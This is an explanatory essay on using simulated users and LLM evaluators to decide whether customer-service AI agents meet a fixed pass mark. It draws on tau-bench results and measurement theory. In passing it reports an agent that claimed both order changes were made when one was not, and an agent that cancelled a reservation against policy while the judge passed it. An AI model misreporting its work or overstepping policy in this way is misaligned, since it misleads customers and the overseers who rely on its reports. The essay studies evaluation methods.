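# Can Simulated Users and Evaluators Support Pass-or-Fail Judgements of AI Agents?

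## Simulated users, simulated evaluators and pass marks

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that holds a conversation and uses software tools to do things such as look up records, change orders and issue refunds. Many companies want such agents for customer service, and before releasing one they need to know how often it will do what the customer wants. Trials with real people are slow, so the usual practice is to test the agent against a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer. Often another model, a simulated evaluator (also known as an LLM judge), reads the finished conversation and scores it in place of a human rater.

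Developers use these scores to make several kinds of decision. The most demanding is pass or fail, which means deciding whether an agent meets a standard set in advance. Following one test conversation through to its score helps show what that decision depends on.

### One task from start to finish

τ-bench (tau, for tool-agent-user) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built a mock airline and a mock online shop. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent under test receives a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. Each of the 115 retail tasks consists of an instruction for the simulated user and a record of the correct changes to the database, and the agent sees neither.

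In the first retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard like the one he got but with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple's system. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. According to the instruction, he is also detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go. The correct outcome is a single call to the exchange tool, listing both old items, both replacements and his credit card.

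The shop's policy limits how the agent may do this. The agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. It must describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must first gather the full list of items to exchange.

In the run that Yao and colleagues present, the agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The simulated user first mentioned a couple of exchanges, declined to give an email address, and offered a name and postcode, which the agent looked up. When the agent asked for details, the simulated user described only the keyboard. The agent retrieved the order and the list of keyboards, found that the preferred model was out of stock, and offered two others. The simulated user chose the one without a backlight, as the instruction required, and agreed to the exchange.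 The agent then called the exchange tool for only the keyboard.

That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the simulated user brought up the thermostat, the agent found the right model, got another yes from the user and called the tool again. The tool returned an error, because the shop exchanges items only from orders marked as delivered. The agent handed the case to a human.

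At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had asked for, though this task has none. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the task's score is their product. Here one item out of two had changed, so the score was 0. A score of this sort, which depends mainly on fixed checks, is a verifiable reward, and an agent's success rate is the share of tasks on which it earns a 1. (The check has faults of its own: an agent can earn a 1 without ever asking for the customer's consent.)

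Yao and colleagues class this failure as a wrong decision by the agent. That is fair, since the agent had the policy and knew from the first message that more than one exchange was coming. But the simulated user also contributed to the failure. A customer who wanted to settle everything at once might well have named both items together, and the same agent might then have passed. Yao and colleagues note that the simulated user approved the single exchange without knowing about the limit, and regard this as realistic because real customers do not know a shop's rules either. That may be true, but the score depends on how often real customers would behave that way, which is a separate question.

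### Acting as the user and judging the result

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and a program does the scoring. The program needs a stored correct answer for every task. Companies seldom have these for their own customers' requests, so many use a second model as the judge. *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), gives a typical set of instructions for such a judge. The judge plays an operations supervisor deciding whether an agent is safe to ship. It reads the full transcript, including tool calls, and considers first whether the agent followed policy, then whether it resolved the task, and then its efficiency and professionalism. It then gives a single score from 1 to 7.

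A judge with those instructions should have little trouble with the keyboard conversation, where the second exchange visibly fails. Other failures are much harder to see. Bodhwani and colleagues describe another task in which the same fictional Mr Rossi wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent identified him, listed the options and reported that both modifications had gone through, but it had left one pending order unchanged, and the verifiable reward was 0. The simulated user still ended the conversation satisfied, and the simulated evaluator gave it 7 out of 7. Three human raters, who saw only the spoken part, gave it an average of 5.5.

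In such a test, a language model can generate the user's side of the conversation, and it can evaluate the agent's performance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes these two jobs. Either can go wrong even when the other goes well.

The most careful count of errors by the simulated user comes from the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which adds a telephone-support setting. Two annotators checked each conversation in a sample against the simulated user's instructions. They found mistakes by the simulated user in 40% of the retail conversations, and in 12% the mistake was serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task. For the airline, the figures were 47% and 13%. In the telephone setting, where the simulated user has tools of its own and less room to improvise, they were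 16% and 6%.

Yao and colleagues had earlier attributed far fewer failures to the simulated user, at most 4% in samples of 50 failed airline conversations. The later figure of 13% is a share of all conversations, not of failures, but converting it widens the gap. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of airline tasks for Barres and colleagues, and at that rate 13% of all conversations would equal nearly a third of the failures. The studies used different models and probably different definitions of user fault. The later count seems more reliable because its annotators checked every user turn against written criteria. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark with much newer models, still attributes some failures to the simulated user.

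A simulated user can also distort the result without making any identifiable mistake if it is easier or harder to deal with than real customers. Agents' success rates with simulated users differ from those with real people, and they change even when a developer replaces one simulated user with another.

A simulated evaluator's errors are easiest to isolate when the conversations stay fixed and only the scoring changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) does this with 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail settings. When the evaluator judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway in a polite exchange, and the evaluator passes the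 conversation.

That example also suggests how the two kinds of error can compound. The judge reads a transcript that the simulated user helped to write. If the simulated user thanks the agent and leaves without noticing that anything is wrong, the judge loses a clue it would otherwise have had. One cannot tell from a single final score which of the two models is responsible for an error. Finding out requires replacing one part and keeping the rest the same. Im did this with the scoring. Zhou and colleagues did it with the user, replacing the simulated user with 451 real people while keeping the agent, the tasks and the database check.

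### Why developers simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is that they are cheaper and faster than people. In the original τ-bench runs, a retail task cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated user. Barres and colleagues, using GPT-4.1 for both, paid about 9 cents and 6 cents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave each participant 35 to 40 minutes to complete four retail tasks. At that pace, running all 115 retail tasks eight times with one agent would take people between 134 and 153 hours. With a simulated user, the same 920 conversations would cost about $133 at the prices Barres and colleagues paid, and they could run overnight. Development teams often change the model, prompt, policy and tools, and as Bodhwani and colleagues point out, a controlled human study of every version would be prohibitively slow.

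Tests with simulated users are easier to repeat than tests with people. Each run starts from the same database state and the same instruction, and the simulated user does not remember earlier attempts, whereas a person who has already done the task knows what is coming. The simulated user's wording still varies between runs because language models sample their replies. Developers can also change the customer's manner while keeping the facts of the request the same. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the default retail user with six personalities, including impatient, distracted and haggling customers, the average success rate of their test agents fell from 0.47 to 0.27. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) likewise reports that strong agents do markedly worse when the simulated user is less cooperative. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing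 what the users were like.

Some measures require many attempts at each task. Yao and colleagues proposed one, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), for jobs such as customer service where consistency matters. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, the estimated pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75, which is the ordinary success rate. The estimated pass^2 is 15/28, about 0.54, and pass^4 is 15/70, about 0.21. The estimated pass^8 is 0 because two of the eight attempts failed.

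The measure can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent solves half the tasks every time and the rest never, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 0.5, but the first has a pass^8 of 0.5 and the second a pass^8 of about 0.004. GPT-4o in 2024 fell between these patterns, with a retail success rate of 61% and a pass^8 just under 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a fair number of tasks reliably. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The best of the 25 that Bodhwani and colleagues tested completed 87% of its retail and airline tasks, although their set-up differs from the one behind the public rankings. Repeated trials are still needed, because scores can vary considerably between them. In *J-tau*, the retail score of the model Kimi-K3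 averaged 49.1% over three trials, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

### Three claims from one table of scores

Suppose a company has five candidate agents, A to E, that would complete 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 of their tasks with real customers. The agents are invented, but their scores fall within the range of 0.28 to 0.87 that Bodhwani and colleagues found when they tested agents with simulated users. The company has set a pass mark of 0.80 because it will not release an agent that fails more than one customer in five. A pass mark is a fixed value that an agent's score must reach, whatever the other agents score.

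The company tests all five with simulated users and puts the scores in a table. It might use the table to claim that E is better than D. That is enough if it has already decided to release one of the five and only wants the best. Bodhwani and colleagues describe this as the routine use, in which the higher-scoring version of an agent is promoted. Or the company might claim that E is better than D by ten percentage points. The size of the difference would matter if E cost twice as much to run and the company had to decide whether the improvement was worth the money.

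The third claim is that E is good enough to release. It rests on comparing E's score with 0.80, a pass mark the company chose with real customers in mind, rather than with the score of D or any other agent. This claim is the subject here, and the first two matter mainly for how far they can help establish it.

The company has to decide from each agent's simulated score because it does not know the five success rates with real customers. If it did, it would pass E and fail the other four. D would miss the pass mark by five points.

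## What ordinal, interval and ratio scores allow one to say

The order of two agents' scores is enough to say that agent E is better than agent D. Saying how much better also requires the distance between the scores, and saying that E passes requires the value of E's score itself. Scores can support some of these claims but not others. Finishing positions in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Temperatures in degrees Celsius can be used to compare gaps, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10 degrees.

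### Four types of scale

The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). In the 1930s the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens replied that measurement takes several forms, and that people measure whenever they assign numbers to things according to a rule. In his account, the type of scale depends on how one can change all its numbers at once without losing the information they represent.

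| Type of scale | Permitted change to every number x | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any replacement that keeps different labels different | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | length, weight |

On an ordinal scale, such as one that only ranks three minerals by hardness, the numbers 1, 10 and 50 work as well as 1, 2 and 3. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. They have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but two temperature differences that are equal on one are equal on the other. Length is measured on a ratio scale, where zero is fixed and only the unit can change, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

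Stevens used the permitted changes to decide which statistics suit which scale. The median suits an ordinal scale, because the middle case stays in the middle under any increasing function. The mean requires at least an interval scale. According to *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021), most psychology students still learn these rules. Teachers often present them more strictly than Stevens did. He conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results and thought that banning it would do no good, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

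### Testing a claim by changing the numbers

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the same idea into a test for whole claims. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change to the numbers. The definition belongs to representational measurement theory, which treats measurement as assigning numbers to things so as to preserve chosen relations among the things. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theory to AI by requiring that one system's number be at least as great as another's exactly when the first system is at least as capable as the second. Perrier also complains that people who evaluate AI rarely use this theory.

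Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the test with the weather. Suppose the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, so it fails the test. A ratio of differences passes. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this is also true in Celsius. A statement that fails is "meaningless" only in a technical sense. The Fahrenheit ratio really is 1.10, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale as well as on the weather.

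Ratings from a simulated evaluator can fail the test more seriously. Suppose an evaluator rates four conversations by each of two new invented agents, F and G, on a scale from 1 to 7, and only the order of the ratings is known to mean anything. A 6 is better than a 5, but nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. The company could then just as well replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 with 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

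| Agent | Original ratings | Average | New labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.50 | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 7.50 |
| G | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.25 | 9, 8, 8, 8 | 8.25 |

F has the higher average with the original labels and G has it with the new ones, although the conversations and their order are unchanged. The new labels make the step from the worst rating to the next one three times as large as the step from 6 to 7. A company might well prefer them if a 1 means the agent cancelled the wrong customer's order and the difference between a 6 and a 7 is only one of tone. But that preference depends on a judgement about how much worse one conversation is than another, which the evaluator's ratings do not provide.

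Some comparisons of averages hold however the categories are relabelled. If F's worst rating were at least as good as G's worst, its second worst at least as good as G's second worst, and so on, no relabelling could give G the higher average. In the example, the order can flip because F has both the worst conversation and the three best. A company can also count conversations instead of averaging ratings. All four of G's conversations are rated 5 or better, compared with three of F's, and those counts stay the same whatever number stands for the category now labelled 5.

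If a scale has only two values, such as 0 and 1, a relabelling that preserves their order cannot reverse a comparison of averages, because it always has the form ax + b with a > 0. This is one advantage of the verifiable reward in τ-bench over a rating from 1 to 7.

### The same score in different inferences

Suppose an agent completes 92 of the 115 retail tasks with simulated users, a success rate of 0.80. Stevens put counting first among the ratio scales, and a rate of zero means that the agent completed nothing. A rate is more tightly fixed than a length because there is no unit to choose. Suppes and Zinnes place relative frequencies on an "absolute scale", which permits no changes to the numbers. As a statement about conversations with simulated users, then, "this agent reaches 0.80" is as meaningful as a numerical statement can be.

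Yet Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, classes average scores on language-model benchmarks as merely ordinal. Questions differ in difficulty, so an average measures how many questions a model got right, not the ability behind the answers. A rise from 50% to 60% may take a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 85% to 95%. The two classifications are compatible because one concerns the number of tasks completed and the other concerns an ability to be inferred from that number.

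Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, so it is not a fixed attribute of data. Their example is a raffle in which guests correctly read the winning number in three ways. The hosts of a reception handed out tickets numbered from 1 as people came in, and 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats it as a label. She then looked around and remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

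If a company knows only that agents which do better with simulated users also do better with its customers, it can use simulated success rates to rank agents, but not to determine how often they will succeed with customers. The success rate with customers could be any increasing function of the simulated rate. Take two agents with simulated rates of 0.40 and 0.80. If the real rate were the square of the simulated rate, their real rates would be 0.16 and 0.64. The better agent would succeed four times as often as the other, but would miss a pass mark of 0.80. If the real rate were the square root of the simulated rate, their real rates would be 0.63 and 0.89. The better agent would then succeed only 1.4 times as often as the other, but would meet the pass mark.

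So a simulated success rate can be a count with a true zero and still be at most ordinal as evidence about people. It may not even be ordinal, since the assumption that better simulated scores go with better real ones needs data to support it. If the company knew that simulated and real success rates were related by a straight line, an improvement of 0.10 in the simulated rate would correspond to the same change in the success rate with real customers anywhere on the scale. To apply a pass mark, it would also need to know the line's slope and height, which it can learn only from an anchor, meaning agents or tasks with known human results.

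### Elo, Bradley–Terry and item response scores

Many scores for AI systems are not rates. Some public leaderboards show people two chatbots' answers to the same question, ask which is better, and turn the votes into a rating. The standard model for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every system has a positive strength v and the chance that system a beats system b is

v_a / (v_a + v_b).

Strengths of 3 and 1 give the stronger system a 75% chance of winning, and so do strengths of 30 and 10, because the prediction depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. Equivalently, it depends only on the difference between their logarithms.

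The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, can be written as the same model in other units. If two players have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

In Elo ratings, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 to about 91%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change these predictions, so a rating of 1,600 cannot be interpreted without knowing who else is in the pool. Five very poor customer-service agents could receive the same ratings as five excellent ones if the votes comparing them split in the same proportions.

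The strengths v do no better, even though they form a ratio scale with a true zero. Their unit is still arbitrary, so "a strength of at least 5" means nothing until someone fixes the unit. Suppes and Zinnes show that one set of comparison data can yield a ratio scale, an interval scale or a difference scale (where one may only add a constant), depending on which formula the analyst uses to represent it. They see no objective reason for choosing among the formulas except convenience of calculation. The choice cannot add information about how good any system is by itself.

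Even the differences between scores can be trusted only as far as the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes. The model requires the odds to multiply. If people prefer chatbot X to Y by two to one and Y to Z by three to one, they must prefer X to Z by six to one, or about 86% of the time. If they instead prefer X to Z by three to one, no set of strengths fits all three comparisons, and the gap between X and Z no longer has the meaning the formula gives it. This could easily happen if preferences depend on the type of question.

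Item response models, which come from educational testing, replace the opponent with a task. In the simplest one, due to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, an agent has an ability θ (theta) and a task has a difficulty δ (delta), and

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ,

where p is the chance that the agent completes the task. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and its unit is the logit. An agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a task with a difficulty of 1, and it would have the same chance if both numbers were higher by 5. To reach 80% it needs a lead of about 1.39 over the task. Whether an ability of 2 is good enough depends on where the tasks lie, and if the data came from simulated users, the difficulties are difficulties with simulated users.

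Federiakin recommends models of this family for leaderboards because, if their assumptions hold, ability estimates lie on an interval scale. The analyst also needs results from a fair number of AI models. Moving from success rates to this scale can change conclusions about the gaps between agents. The real success rates of agents A to E rise in equal steps from 0.45 to 0.85. If all the tasks were equally difficult, their log-odds would be −0.20, 0.20, 0.62, 1.10 and 1.73, so the step from A to B would be 0.40 and the step from D to E would be 0.64. Someone studying ability might reasonably say that E's lead over D is a larger achievement than B's lead over A, but for someone counting satisfied customers the two leads are equal.

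### The dispute over the rules

Critics attacked the rules about permitted statistics almost as soon as textbooks took them up. The most famous attack is a story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), in which a retired professor sells shirt numbers to college teams from a vending machine. After the sophomores have bought theirs, the freshmen buy 1,600 and complain that their numbers are too low. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, which nobody may add or average. A statistician averages them anyway, replying that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from. The numbers that went into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The difference is ten times the standard error for a random sample of that size, so the statistician concludes that someone has probably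 tampered with the machine.

The statistician's conclusion is plainly sensible, so the rules seem to be wrong. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the story refutes the rules only on the hidden premise that the numbers are nominal with respect to the question the statistician answers. The numbers are nominal when they are used to tell players apart, but the statistician uses them to draw a conclusion about the machine. Their average indicates how far the machine is biased towards low or high numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that this bias lies on an interval scale, which would make averaging permissible.

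This reply seems right, and it concedes the critics' important point that one cannot tell a scale type from the numbers alone. It also applies closely to simulated scores. A statistical test can show beyond reasonable doubt that an agent's success rate with a given simulated user is above 0.80. The test is valid, and its conclusion is about that simulated user, much as the statistician's was about the machine. Applying the conclusion to customers requires a further argument, which more simulated conversations do not supply.

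Velleman and Wilkinson object on broader grounds, mainly to textbooks and software that ask for the scale type first and then forbid certain analyses. They point out that percentages do not fit any of the four scale types well because they are bounded at both ends. They also cite the statistician John Tukey's argument about instruments with small calibration errors. Measurements from such an instrument are not strictly on an interval scale, but treating them only as rankings would discard most of their information. Velleman and Wilkinson would have the analyst start from the question, reach a conclusion, and then check whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale that the conclusion requires.

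The two sides disagree less here than the tone of the debate suggests. Suppes and Zinnes had already allowed for approximate scales. If one knows only the order of the gaps between three objects numbered 1, 1.5 and 3, the third could have any number above 2 while the first two stay fixed. With twenty or more objects and no wildly unequal gaps, fixing two of the numbers allows the others to vary only a little. Whether a simulated success rate can be used with a pass mark likewise depends in practice on how large the distortion could be. If a company had good evidence that simulated and real success rates never differed by more than 0.05, a simulated rate of 0.90 would be enough to conclude that an agent met a pass mark of 0.80, but a rate of 0.82 would not settle whether it did.

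Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether psychological attributes are quantities at all. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 2000 that this is an empirical hypothesis, and that psychologists had gone on assigning numbers to abilities without testing it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered in 2004 that item response models do test it, because they make predictions that data can contradict. Such a test also involves the models' other assumptions, but that is true of tests in any science. Michell replied that the spacing of the scores comes from an assumption about error. If people answered without any error, each would solve every task below a certain difficulty and none above it, and the results would reveal only an order. Advocates of Rasch's method, such as Wright in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, instead present it as a deliberate way of building an interval scale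 from qualitative observations.

Michell's point applies to AI agents. If one chatbot won every comparison with another, Bradley–Terry would give no finite gap between them, so the measured distance depends on some upsets occurring. The distances can still be useful, since upsets do occur and Bradley–Terry models often predict them well. But a pass mark stated as a success rate does not require knowing whether "customer-service ability" is a quantity, because a company can count the customers whose requests an agent completes.

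Researchers who evaluate search engines have had a similar argument over averages. A common metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first useful result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Suppose one engine's first useful result is in position 1 for one query and position 5 for another, while a rival's is in position 2 for both. The first engine has the better average reciprocal rank, 0.6 against 0.5, but the rival has the better average position, 2 against 3. Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Norbert Fuhr argued in 2021 that metrics like this one are not interval scales, so researchers should not average them without converting them first. They proposed mapping the values to equally spaced points. Alistair Moffat replied in 2022 that equal spacing is unnecessary. In his view, the metric represents how useful each list of results is to the person searching,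 and its steps are deliberately unequal because a drop from first position matters more to that person than a drop from fourth to fifth.

Moffat's defence works if the numbers reflect usefulness, which is a claim about people that one can investigate. Anyone who averages an evaluator's ratings from 1 to 7 can use the same defence, but they would have to show, or at least argue, that each step on the scale is worth about as much to the company or its customers as the next. Listing seven evenly spaced numbers in the evaluator's instructions does not show this.

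### A scale built by language-model raters

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) directly examines what happens to a scale when language models replace people. It scales social media comments, not AI agents, by how hateful they are, using a collection of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated. The raters had answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from mild matters, such as its sentiment and whether it is disrespectful, to whether it dehumanises people, calls for violence or supports genocide. One of the ten is the more general question of whether the comment is hate speech.

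The statistical model extends the Rasch model. The log-odds that a rater picks one answer over the next milder one equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the severity of the rater, minus a threshold for that answer. "Severity" can mislead, since a severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. All the quantities share one scale in logits, which makes it possible to separate the hatefulness of a comment from a rater's tendency to flag everything.

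Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. They built one scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the scale built from people's answers. The comments fell in much the same order on both scales, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.916. On a leaderboard, this correlation would look like strong support for replacing the human raters.

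The results for the questions were more mixed. Each scale has its own arbitrary origin, so Sachdeva and Boudol could not compare the difficulties directly. They shifted the human scale until the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both, and compared distances from that point. The questions about respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on the two scales. Those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale, so a comment had to be far more extreme before the models would agree. Two questions also changed rank, as the general hate speech question was easier relative to the others on the models' scale and the dehumanisation question was harder. Using the sentiment question as the link is a convention. If they had used the genocide question instead, the difficulties of the severe questions would have matched more closely across the two scales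 and those of the mild questions less closely, but the correlation between the comments' scores would still have been 0.916.

A further analysis used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, to place the models on the human scale. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning that they flagged comments more readily. They were especially quick to apply the general hate speech label, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide they were mostly less ready to flag comments than their overall severity would predict. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take these questions more literally than people do. A platform that removed every comment labelled as hate speech would probably remove more with any of these models as the rater than with a typical person, even though the models rank the comments in almost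 the same order as people do.

The models' severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the question about genocide came first, most of the models became less willing to give the more hateful answers. The effect was statistically clear for the four models that scored lowest on a general index of capability. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Such a shift can change how many comments cross a fixed threshold while barely changing their order.

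## Why a correct ranking does not settle a pass mark

Even if its simulated users put all five agents in the right order, the company cannot yet tell whether the best one reaches the pass mark of 0.80. The argument needs three premises:

1. Each agent has a success rate with real customers, H, and it deserves to pass if H is at least c. Here c is 0.80.
2. An agent's success rate with simulated users, S, depends only on H, and a higher H always gives a higher S. In symbols, S = f(H), where f is an increasing function that is the same for every agent.
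3. The company knows S for each agent and knows that f is increasing, but it knows nothing else about f.

Because f is increasing, H is at least c exactly when S is at least f(c). So the correct pass mark for simulated scores is f(c), the simulated score of an agent that succeeds with exactly 80% of customers. But the company cannot work out f(c), because it has only a list of simulated scores in the right order, and that list would be the same wherever f(c) fell.

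Five agents can pass or fail in 32 combinations, but a correct ranking rules out every combination in which a worse agent passes while a better one fails. Six combinations remain, ranging from no agent passing, to only E passing, to D and E passing, and so on up to all five. f(c) alone determines which of the six is right.

### Two simulators with the same ranking

Here are the same five agents with their scores from two fictional simulators, one easier to deal with than real customers and the other harder.

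| Agent | People | Lenient simulator | Harsh simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Agents at 0.80 or above | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three columns rank the agents in the same order. If the company applied its pass mark directly to the lenient simulator's scores, it would release D, which fails a quarter of its customers. If it used the harsh simulator's scores, it would reject E, which is good enough.

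Errors of this size occur in practice. In the human study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users, a gap close to that for agent C with the lenient simulator. With four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people.

Simulated evaluators also differ in severity. Bodhwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 of a point lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the two models ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. When counting satisfactory conversations, they required a rating of 5 from Claude but only 4 from GPT, in effect adjusting the pass mark to suit the evaluator. They needed the actual ratings to do this, because the rankings alone would not have revealed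 the difference in severity. The adjustment makes the two evaluators comparable, but it does not establish which of them, if either, is as strict as a person.

### What an anchor adds

An interval scale is neither necessary nor sufficient for applying a pass mark, although people sometimes say that a ranking needs an ordinal scale and a pass mark needs an interval scale. Mineral hardness is ordinal, but a buyer who wants stone at least as hard as quartz can try to scratch each sample with a piece of quartz, without knowing how much harder quartz is than anything else. A thermometer whose readings are all off by the same unknown amount still shows correctly that today is five degrees warmer than yesterday, but it cannot show whether water will freeze. Elo ratings have the same limitation because their origin is arbitrary.

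The piece of quartz is an anchor, and so is a reading taken in melting ice. Suppose the company has tested D and E with people as well as with the lenient simulator, and so can use them as anchors. It can now judge a new agent from order alone:

- If the new agent scores 0.93 or more with the lenient simulator, it does at least as well with people as E does, so it passes.
- If it scores 0.86 or less, it does no better with people than D does, so it fails.
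- If it scores between 0.86 and 0.93, the company cannot decide without more evidence.

The harsh simulator would work just as well, even though its scores are 0.58 and 0.70 instead of 0.86 and 0.93, and no agent reaches 0.80 with it. The company does not need to know how much either simulator differs from people, or whether the gaps between scores are meaningful.

A company can test an undecided agent with people, making it another anchor and narrowing the undecided range. If an agent with a simulated score of 0.90 had a success rate of 0.78 with people, only scores between 0.90 and 0.93 would still be in doubt. If the company later changed its simulated user, it could keep the human results and rerun only the simulated tests on the anchor agents.

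This method can pass an agent only if the company already has an anchor that passes. A company that had tested only A, B and C with people could use them to reject weak candidates, but it could never pass a strong one, however far its simulated score exceeded theirs. Companies may well be in this position when they set a pass mark that no earlier agent has reached.

A stronger assumption about f can make up for missing anchors. If f is a straight line, any two anchors determine it, and the company can then place any pass mark. With human rates H₁ and H₂ and simulated scores S₁ and S₂,

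f(c) = S₁ + (c − H₁) × (S₂ − S₁) / (H₂ − H₁).

With D and E as anchors for the lenient simulator, this gives 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.07/0.10 = 0.895. With A and B, it gives 0.90. Either pass mark correctly passes E and fails D.

The assumption can fail, as it does with the harsh simulator. With A and B as anchors, the line puts the pass mark at 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.08/0.10 = 0.58, which equals D's score, so D passes although it should fail. The harsh simulator's scores rise faster among good agents than among poor ones, and the company cannot see this from two poor agents. A line through D and E would have put the mark at 0.64. An assumption about shape matters most when the pass mark lies outside the range of the anchors, where the company has the least evidence for it.

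One anchor is enough if the simulator's error is the same for every agent. If the company used only A, it would set the harsh simulator's pass mark at 0.65, which happens to give the right verdict on all five agents. It would set the lenient simulator's pass mark at 0.97 and wrongly fail E, because that simulator's error is 0.17 for A but only 0.08 for E.

### When agents do not share one curve

So far f has been the same for every agent, which means that two agents with equal success among customers must also do equally well with the simulator. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tend to give most of the relevant details at the start, whereas people often give them only when asked. An agent that is bad at asking questions would therefore gain more from simulation than one that is good at it. If such an agent succeeded with 0.70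 of people but scored 0.95 with the lenient simulator, the company would pass it by comparison with E.

A new agent is also more likely than an old one to break the pattern if its developers used the simulator to improve it. The agent may have learned to handle behaviour specific to that simulator, which would raise S more than H. The anchors would not show this if they date from before the training.

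The study by Zhou and colleagues cannot show how often this happens. They tested 31 simulators but had people talk to only one agent, GPT-5.2, so they found only one point on each simulator's curve. When they repeated part of the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the simulators ranked in much the same order of realism, but no people talked to that agent.

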